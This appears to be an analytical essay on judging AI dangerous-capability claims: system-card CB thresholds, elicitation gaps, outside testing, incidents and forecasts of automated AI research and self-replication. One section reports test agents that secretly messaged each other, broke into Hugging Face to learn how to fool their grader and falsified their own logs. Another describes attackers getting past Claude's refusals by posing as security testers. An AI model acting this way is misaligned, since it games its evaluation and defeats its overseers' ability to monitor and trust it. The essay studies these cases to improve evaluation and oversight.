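Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to replace the extremely specialised experts needed for a novel weapons project. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

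Anthropic says it placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. This reasoning is sensible if Mythos 5.1 was well below the threshold. But any mistake in assessing Mythos 5.1 carries over to Opus 5.5, and small capability gains from one model to the next can add up, as they can with open-weight releases.

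Anyone checking the earlier finding has to go back to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, covers the public evidence for that finding.

The finding does well on threat relevance. The threshold specifies an actor (a well-resourced team), an obstacle (scarce expertise) and an outcome (a novel weapon). Anthropic also based its decision on particular failures of the model, which lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas and did not give well-calibrated technical advice. Readers can tell what kind of improvement would matter, though it is harder to tell how much would be enough.

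The scoring is weaker. Most of the evidence came from experts who questioned the model and graded it subjectively. The reviewers think fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if all three found the model inadequate and were a random sample of suitable experts, the 95% upper bound on the share of experts who would disagree with them would be 63%.

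Elicitation may also have been poor on one automated test of RNA sequence design. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two or three hours on it, and gave the model two hours of tool use, a specialised processor and one million tokens. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the resources. The gap looks even larger at the reviewers' own prices, because two or three hours of a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour costs $300 to $750, while a million tokens costs $50. Cost is a crude measure of effort, but a million tokens is also small compared with the budgets in AISI's hacking tests, in which models kept improving well beyond 10 million. The reviewers sensibly ask Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger budget.

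That test at least has a human baseline. For the performance group, readers would also want the number of runs and the spread of scores. Expert probing involves about one trial per specialist, so it yields few runs and little information about the spread.

The reviewers agree with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to reach CB-2. They are more worried that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, although it had given outsiders a similar version to assess other risks. On this evidence, Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2, and therefore so is Opus 5.5, but the evidence is too limited to rule the capability out with much confidence.

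### The criticism of the 2025 reports

A year earlier, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He found that the companies often published impressive scores and then declared the model safe without explaining why the scores implied this.

OpenAI reported four tests of its o3 model's biology knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on the first, which OpenAI described as "reaching saturation", meaning it was becoming too easy to be informative. On the other three, it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, but had not reached that point. It didn't explain what result would have changed that conclusion.

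Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottleneck stages. DeepMind published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests with no human comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether it thought the model was weaker than an expert or that even an expert-level model would be safe.

Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and it repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was the weaker model. This comparison is less informative than the one Anthropic later made for Opus 5.5, because a model weaker than one above the threshold could be on either side of it, while a model about as capable as one below the threshold is probably below it too.

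The cyber reports had similar gaps. OpenAI wrote that its models couldn't succeed often enough at professional-level hacking puzzles, but didn't say what score would be high enough. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had done "generally" better on one set of three cyber ranges than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them. DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible, but it didn't give a threshold either.

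Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies were getting less out of their models than they could. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24 on a subset of AI research tasks. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models, though Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

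Stein-Perlman describes these elicitation examples as cherry-picked, so they don't show how common the problem was. Judging by Active Site's trial, which used models from the same three companies, OpenAI and DeepMind may well have been right about novices, at least in the laboratory, but their readers had no good way to know this from a set of high scores.

### What changed in 2026

In its newer cards, Anthropic describes the weaknesses that keep a model below CB-2, which goes some way towards what Stein-Perlman wanted, and is more open about doubt. The *Claude Fable 5* card, from June, calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is consistent with the decision, because a model can help a team a good deal without replacing its scarcest experts, but a reader told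 only that the model was "below CB-2" would be much more reassured.

At the same time, the conclusions depend more on judgement and less on scores. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that links its tests to safeguards. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, the new version puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing the overall risk. Mythos Preview had also reached the top of many of the concrete tests. A test can't show that a model is below a threshold once the model gets nearly full marks, so the developer has to rely on something else.

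Outsiders find this hard to check. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on another of Anthropic's cards, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the autonomy tests are "fully saturated" and that the company is "going on vibes". He is harsher about OpenAI in *GPT 5.5*, where he calls that model's card thin and doubts that its tests would have detected a new dangerous capability, although he thought the model was far enough from the danger level for this not to matter.

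Thresholds have also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research among its changes. A finding of "not CB-2" in June may therefore refer to a different standard than the same finding in September, so comparing the two requires comparing the definitions first.

When a developer accepts that its model has a dangerous capability, its case for safety depends on its safeguards, so it also needs evidence that they work. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that filters meant to block conversations about biological weapons were off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Anthropic disclosed the failure, which affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, in the same August report.

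Anthropic later had another model search those exchanges. The model flagged 1,197, most of them from Anthropic staff or safety exercises. People read the remaining 62 and found no clear malicious use, though the search could have missed some. Anthropic raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", partly because it now thinks other undiscovered failures are more likely. The capability tests in its system cards could not have revealed this problem.

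### Present, absent and "cannot rule out"

A developer may add the same safeguards when it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability as when it finds the capability present, so readers can easily mistake the first finding for a weaker form of the second.

OpenAI's cyber announcements in 2026 show the difference. On 5 February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical", the level above. On 1 September it designated Astra its first Critical model.

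The February date marks a precaution, and only the September announcement is a finding that the capability is present, so the seven months between them don't measure how long AI systems took to get from High to Critical. OpenAI's models may have reached High some time after February, or earlier without anyone noticing.

The August statement was a good reason to strengthen safeguards, because missing a dangerous capability could cause serious harm, but it was poor evidence that Astra had the capability. By December the evidence was much stronger, and some came from outside the company, because AISI had run both Astra models on Zero Energy.

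Anthropic writes that it "treats" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which commits it to safeguards but doesn't claim that anyone has demonstrated the whole capability. It denies that the model has CB-2 capabilities, and such a denial requires stronger evidence. It also writes that it sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive hacking capabilities. How reassuring this is depends on how likely its tests were to detect that ability.

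### Incentives and outside testers

McCaslin and colleagues describe several industries that hid or distorted evidence of harm, including tobacco companies and Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. Those companies wanted their products to look safe. An AI developer has the same motive, but a finding of danger may also bring it publicity, and perhaps support for regulations that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

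Since the bias could go either way, it helps to consider whether an announcement went against the company's interests. OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers when it designated the model Critical, which presumably lost it some sales. Anthropic had little to gain from announcing that its biological filters had been off for eleven months. Statements like these are more credible than ones that serve the company's interests, though the company can still be mistaken.

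An outside tester doesn't profit from the release and may get better performance from the model than the developer did, as METR did with Sonnet 3.6. How much the tester adds depends on the terms of the evaluation. METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release, without payment, and had access to the model for 10 business days. It used five tasks to examine whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

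In the system card, Anthropic writes that external testing was "consistent with" its conclusion that Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing its researchers. METR explains that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, though some readers will take the phrase to mean that METR confirmed the conclusion. METR's work also covered only AI research, so it can't support the CB-2 verdict, which needed an outside check at least as much.

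Readers of any outside evaluation should find out who chose the questions, how long the testers had, which version of the model they used, whether they saw private evidence and who could change the text. The Mythos 5.1 review proposes that outsiders see all the private data behind a chemical and biological risk decision and be able to ask follow-up questions. SecureBio had already produced a report of this kind on one of Anthropic's risk reports, so the proposal looks practical.

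### The break-in at Hugging Face

Real incidents avoid one weakness of tests, which is that the target was built to be solvable. But nobody controls the conditions of an incident, and the people who hold the records may have good reasons not to publish them. To interpret an incident, a reader needs to know what the model did without human help, what access it had, who saw the logs and how many attempts failed.

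In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they shared a system for installing software, and some found they could use it to leave messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

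No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, and they looked for a way to fool the scoring program. They soon worked out how to generate the "flags" that would prove success, but expected the program to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. According to METR, OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the program would have accepted the flags they already had.

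The agents' circumstances helped them considerably. OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for the test, and METR thinks these would probably have blocked many of the actions. One agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The agents also used an enormous amount of computation, with many individual records running to millions of tokens. So the incident supports claims about what a large group of cooperating agents can do with that much computation and no cyber filters, but it doesn't show that one agent, or a user of the public product, could have done the same.

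It is also weak evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, the best-known model involved, because METR attributes only about 5% of the agents to that model and about 95% to an unreleased research model.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They saw about 1,300 agent records, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, then provided a much broader set after METR pointed out the limitations. METR then traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in its records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

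The records contained far too much text for three people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them, with about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made errors, and METR couldn't rule out that they were misleading it about the behaviour of other agents, some of which were copies of the same model. The agents under investigation had also learned to falsify parts of their own records. The false entries METR found, in about 7% of the records, were all small and obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

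The agents failed in their main aim, since METR found no sign that they had learned to fool the scoring program by 13 July, and several wrecked their own runs while experimenting. But the number of failures is hard to interpret because the 700 agents shared their discoveries. Once one had found a way in, the others could copy it. For estimating how often such an attack would succeed, the whole incident is closer to a single trial than to 700 independent ones.

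One trial is enough to show that such an attack is possible. This attack is better confirmed than most incidents because it reached a real company's servers, and Hugging Face's own account of when it cut the agents off matches METR's records.

OpenAI set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates, agreed to seven questions and could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR reports that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigation didn't cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were, or a related compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US agency that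 investigates plane crashes.

METR was more positive, and praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders in early and sharing more data when they asked. It admitted that its wish not to discourage other companies from doing the same affected some of its decisions about wording and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the broader inquiry METR would like. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.

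### The espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers broke into a small number of them.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The figure is hard to use without knowing what Anthropic counted. If an agent sends 900 routine commands and an expert makes the 100 choices that determine whether the attack succeeds, the agent has taken 90% of the actions, but a novice still couldn't run the campaign. If the people only approved each stage, almost anyone could have done their part.

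The attackers also built a scaffold that connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools, and got around its refusals by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. The report is therefore evidence of what capable attackers could do with Claude and their own software, but it provides little evidence of what Claude would do for someone who merely asked.

Anthropic saw Claude's side of the campaign but didn't publish logs or name the victims. Critics pointed out that it also left out the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that security companies normally share to help others look for the same attackers. Some researchers quoted by Ars Technica doubted that attackers were getting so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also had to correct its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several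 per second.

The report contains some evidence against Anthropic's more dramatic claims. Most of the targets apparently escaped, and Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery. Including this evidence makes Anthropic's account more believable. Based on the published evidence, attackers probably used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign, but the 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate. The break-in at Hugging Face makes a high degree of autonomy more plausible for 2026 models, but it can't confirm what an older model did in 2025.

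Reports of biological misuse are even harder to check. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* covers a 2026 report in which Anthropic identified about 35 potentially concerning research efforts over 30 days. The people in its five case studies were working scientists who had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic couldn't be certain that any of them intended harm, and it didn't name their institutions or countries. Although conversations can reveal what users wanted from a model, they rarely show whether the answers worked in a laboratory or whether the scientists could have managed without them.

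### The ransomware paper

Some claims fail at a much earlier stage. In 2025, researchers from the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells cybersecurity products, circulated the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. They analysed more than 2,800 ransomware incidents, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, and reported that about 80% involved attackers who used AI.

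The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper ridiculous. He objected that it gave no evidence for listing nearly every major ransomware group as using AI, and that it included malware that had been inactive for years. MIT Sloan took the paper down that autumn and said it was being updated in response to recent reviews.

Even a reader without Beaumont's knowledge of criminal groups had reason to be suspicious of the paper's wording. The 80% referred to incidents attributed to "threat actors utilizing AI", so it counted attacks by whether the group was thought to use AI in general, not by whether AI was used in each attack. If a gang carries out 100 attacks and uses a chatbot only to translate one ransom note, this method counts all 100 as AI-driven. Only one of them involved AI, and even then the AI may not have affected whether the victim paid.

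## Judging systems that nobody has built yet

An investigator can ask to see the logs of a real attack, but people who make a projected claim about a system that doesn't exist yet have to rely on indirect evidence. Testing the system after it is built may be too late. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that a powerful system with harmful goals could escape human control during training or internal use, before anyone has tested the finished model.

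### Breaking the claim into parts

Suppose somebody claims that by the end of 2028 an AI company could build a system that develops its own successor without human help. The claim is hard to judge as a whole, but a reader can work through it in five steps:

1. List the components the system would need, including physical resources.
2. Mark which components someone has already demonstrated, and under what conditions.
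3. Look for evidence that the components work together.
4. Estimate the cost and time of the remaining work.
5. Name a result that would refute the claim, and the date by which it should be available.

The Nth Country Experiment shows why the list has to include physical resources. From 1964 to 1967, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, paid three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. The laboratory gave them some technical and computing support, and its experts judged their design credible. But the physicists didn't have to obtain the nuclear material, and nobody built the weapon. The experiment suggested that a few people could design a weapon in a few years for a government that already had the material and the factories, but a group without the material and factories would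 still have faced the most expensive part of the work.

Knowing how to build an AI system is less informative than knowing how to build a bomb, because the builder may not know what the finished system will do. Barnett and Thiergart note that developers don't know a model's capabilities until they test it, and sometimes not even then. A company could know exactly how to train a larger model, have enough chips to do it, and still be wrong about whether the model could do research.

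Components that work separately can fail when combined because small errors add up. If a project requires 50 decisions and a system gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all 50 right only about 36% of the time. It could do much better if it noticed and corrected its mistakes. Evidence that it can recover from errors may therefore be more valuable than a higher score on any single component.

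The cost of the remaining work depends on what is missing. If the system needs ten times as much computation, an analyst can estimate the cost of the chips and electricity. If it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, the analyst can't estimate the cost, and the projected claim is false for now, even if somebody has the idea next year, because known methods aren't enough.

Without the fifth step, no failure can disprove the claim. Someone who says that AI "will" automate research can answer any disappointing result by saying that the next model will do it.

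### What the usual evidence is worth

People usually support projected claims with trends, demonstrated components, expert forecasts or assurances from the builders.

The most widely cited trend is in METR's 50% time horizons. The 2025 paper that proposed the measure found that these horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Extrapolating at that rate from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 gives about six hours for April 2026. But according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, could work for "at least" 16 hours. The prediction was too low by a factor of at least 2.5, even though the trend behind it was well supported. Anthropic and AISI now put the doubling time at roughly four months.

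The choice of rate matters even more for the next prediction. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Models would reach that level around mid-2027 if the doubling time is four months, and around spring 2028 if it is seven. Both dates assume that 16 hours is the true starting point, but METR said the model was at the upper end of what its existing tasks could measure.

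A trend also continues only while its causes do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. Public opposition or a shortage of electricity or money could slow that growth. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because the curves show no sign of flattening. This is weak evidence, since a shortage of money or electricity could stop growth without the curves flattening first.

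Demonstrated components are better evidence than trends because someone has observed them, but they can mislead when the real obstacle is a part nobody has tested. In the biology trials, for example, better protocols did not guarantee success in the laboratory.

Forecasters can use information that no single measurement captures. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously. These forecasts are about different events, so they don't necessarily conflict. A company could automate its research without tripling the speed of progress if it lacked the chips to run enough experiments.

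Forecasters are most trustworthy when they have often been right about similar questions. Barnett and Thiergart warn that there may be too few generations of models before a dangerous one for forecasters to build such a record. Even AISI was wrong in its prediction about its own cyber range, Zero Energy.

Builders know things that outsiders don't, including the results of unreleased experiments. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. The statement included no budget, deadline or test, so no later event could show that it was wrong. Altman had called predicting a model's capabilities before training "a fun guessing game" in a 2023 *Financial Times* interview that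 Barnett and Thiergart quote. Both statements could be sincere, since a company can know what it intends to build without knowing whether it will work.

People who build AI have been confident and badly wrong before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. An assurance deserves more weight when it includes details that outsiders can check. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. But the 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution, so readers can't tell which decisions people still made.

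### AI that does AI research without people

People often call this prospect recursive self-improvement, but they don't agree on what the phrase means. In a July note, METR (2026) found that some people use it for any feedback from better models to further improvements, while others require progress to speed up continually or the whole process to run without people. By the first definition, it has already begun. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and distinguish the claim that AI could do the research as well as people at the same cost from the claim that progress would then keep accelerating without more staff or chips. The first claim can be true without the second if new improvements become harder to find.

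Most of the public evidence on the first claim concerns components. The fullest test of open-ended research is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The table combines its results with others.

| Component | Best evidence | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code and running experiments | Agents did the engineering for two research projects | Kirgis and colleagues | Demonstrated |
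| Reproducing published results | Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later | Anthropic | Demonstrated on one test |
| Improving a program against a fixed measure | Models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours | Cunningham and colleagues | Demonstrated on selected problems |
| Fixing complex faults | Low pass rates | Cunningham and colleagues | Unreliable |
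| Choosing the next step in a project | Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time | Cunningham and colleagues | Partly demonstrated |
| Answering an open-ended research question | Expert reviewers rejected both papers | Kirgis and colleagues | Not demonstrated |

#### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic has published the most direct evidence that the components are starting to work together. It reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is level AL4 on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates")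 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its July work records, which it sorted into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The large sample is a strength, but both steps relied on Anthropic's own models, which might reflect the company's optimism or misread what people had contributed. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could check the ratings by interviewing the people who did a random sample of the tasks.

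Even an accurate 26% wouldn't mean that research had become 26% faster. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of research time and now took none, research would be about 1.35 times as fast, all else equal. If AI made 90% of the work three times as fast, the overall speed-up would be 2.5. Even if that 90% took no time, the remaining 10% would limit the speed-up to a factor of ten. Anthropic has already met this problem, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

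A newer Anthropic study of its own workforce suggests that human attention is scarce more generally. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, the agents employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the study counted that waiting as working time, six agent hours contained about 1.2 hours of activity. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

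Engineers at Anthropic submit about five times as many code changes as they did six months earlier, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, though the study cautions that more code isn't necessarily better code. Nobody has yet shown that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Even if it had, that would be hard to establish, because an analyst would have to separate AI's effect from the effects of rapid growth in staff and chips. Staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

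#### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can take on a whole research project. They call their method a shadow evaluation. Researchers who have written an unpublished paper give an agent the paper's central question, without their findings or any hint about a promising approach. They then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Because the researchers' paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

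The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities language models can adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for experiments, and internet access.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the scaffold, and they later extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own early ideas, but discarded them after small, poorly designed tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

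More money or time probably wouldn't have helped, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own automated reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents needed to start again, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The system could propose ideas, run experiments and criticise the results, but it failed to combine these abilities by using the criticism to choose a better project.

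Two rejections are a very small sample. Even if the two projects had been selected at random, the 95% upper bound on the agents' success rate would be 78%. The low scores and the records of what went wrong are more informative than the number of rejections. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw many of the same failures. That agent used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, leaving little to test the best one properly.

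The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and publish the reviews, along with the agent logs for the paper that is now public. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research.

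Before the experiments, the team asked twelve collaborators to predict the results. The median chance they gave for a weak acceptance or better was 30%, so the rejections were not very surprising. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. A sceptic who had listed engineering ability as the missing component would now have to remove it.

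It is still unclear how much the remaining weakness matters. Companies may be able to make a lot of progress by having agents improve measurable quantities, such as the speed of a training program, while a few people choose the research directions. The rejected papers are good evidence that agents could not do research without people in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence that they could not do it with very few people.

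#### Whether progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether better models currently speed up research enough to make progress self-sustaining. In their model, a more capable AI adds to research effort, the extra effort produces better algorithms, and better algorithms produce a more capable AI. Progress keeps accelerating without additional staff or chips if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times e \times c > 1.$$

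Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which rises as training a model to a given level takes less computation, and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. The first term therefore measures how much progress a given increase in effort produces. The second term, $e$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. The third, $c$, is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

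Assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, the first term is 1. Epoch's data give a $c$ of about 6.5. One extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%, to produce another full point.

To estimate the real figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the earlier model gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain comes to

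$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087,$$

or about 9% per point. At that rate, each point leads to only a little over half of another, so the feedback helps but gradually fades. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

The fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from people's impressions of their own work. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only about 2% to 4% per point. Making staff faster also doesn't raise total research effort by the same proportion, because research needs chips for experiments as well as labour.

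Changing the other numbers could move the conclusion in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. If research effort is instead growing fivefold a year, the threshold rises to about 23%. Faster growth in effort is quite possible, because OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

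The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and later models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. In the METR note, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill called the paper's calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is a reason to doubt that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun, but it is a poor basis for predicting that it won't begin by 2028.

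An acceleration might also be narrow. Agents improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think a rapid acceleration in these areas is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous because it might include hacking, where an agent can often check whether an attack has worked. Progress on hands-on biology might remain slow.

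There is strong evidence that AI now does much of the engineering in AI research, but only weak evidence that known methods are enough to replace people entirely. The missing component seems to be the judgement to recognise a failing project and choose a better one. Nobody can yet estimate how much work it would take to develop that judgement, because nobody knows whether more of the current kind of training will produce it.

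A larger set of shadow evaluations would help test the claim about the end of 2028. If the strongest models of late 2027 still failed at nearly all of 40 varied projects, the claim would be very doubtful. Success on most of them would remove the best current objection to it. To demonstrate the whole claim, a developer would have to let a system produce a better successor and let outsiders confirm from the records that no person had chosen the experiments or repaired the work.

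### Systems that copy themselves

Self-replication means an AI system copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and keeps the copies running. AISI tests the steps separately, including getting the model's weights, obtaining money and computing power, and setting up copies that keep working. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on these tasks in controlled settings rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

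Systems with the same 60% average can have very different chances of completing the whole sequence. If a system succeeds at each of four steps 60% of the time, it completes all four about 13% of the time. If it succeeds 80% of the time at three steps and never at the fourth, its average is still 60%, but it can't replicate at all. The score on the weakest necessary step is therefore more informative than the average.

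Making one copy is also much easier than spreading. Suppose each copy can try ten times to create another before somebody shuts it down. If 5% of attempts succeed, each copy produces an average of 0.5 new copies, and the population dies out. If 20% succeed, each produces an average of two, and the population grows until defenders respond or the money runs out.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face completed some comparable steps, such as entering another company's systems. But METR's account doesn't describe them moving their own weights to computers they controlled and paying to keep them running.

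The remaining work depends on which model the system uses. A system based on a leading closed model would have to steal well-protected weights and find expensive specialised computers. One based on an open-weight model would not have to steal the weights, and if the model is small, the system can run on cheaper machines, though it may be worse at earning money and avoiding detection.

No published test appears to have shown the whole sequence under realistic conditions. Testers could run such a test safely on an isolated network with simulated cloud companies, identity checks, payments and a security team that searches for copies. They should give the system only the money and access named in the claim, and measure whether the number of working copies keeps growing after the defenders start to respond.

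## The case for and against feasibility today

Both sides often argue about dangerous AI in general. They use hacking results to support claims about pathogens, or laboratory failures to dismiss claims about hacking. Most of these arguments are strong in one domain and weak in another, so they have to be judged premise by premise.

The case for feasibility has five premises:

1. Existing systems show dangerous abilities when testers switch the safeguards off.
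2. Safeguards and restricted access limit who can use a system, not what engineers can build.
3. Open-weight models reach the same abilities within months.
4. Test results are floors, because better elicitation could raise them.
5. Forecasters and test-builders have repeatedly expected slower progress.

### What safeguards-off tests support

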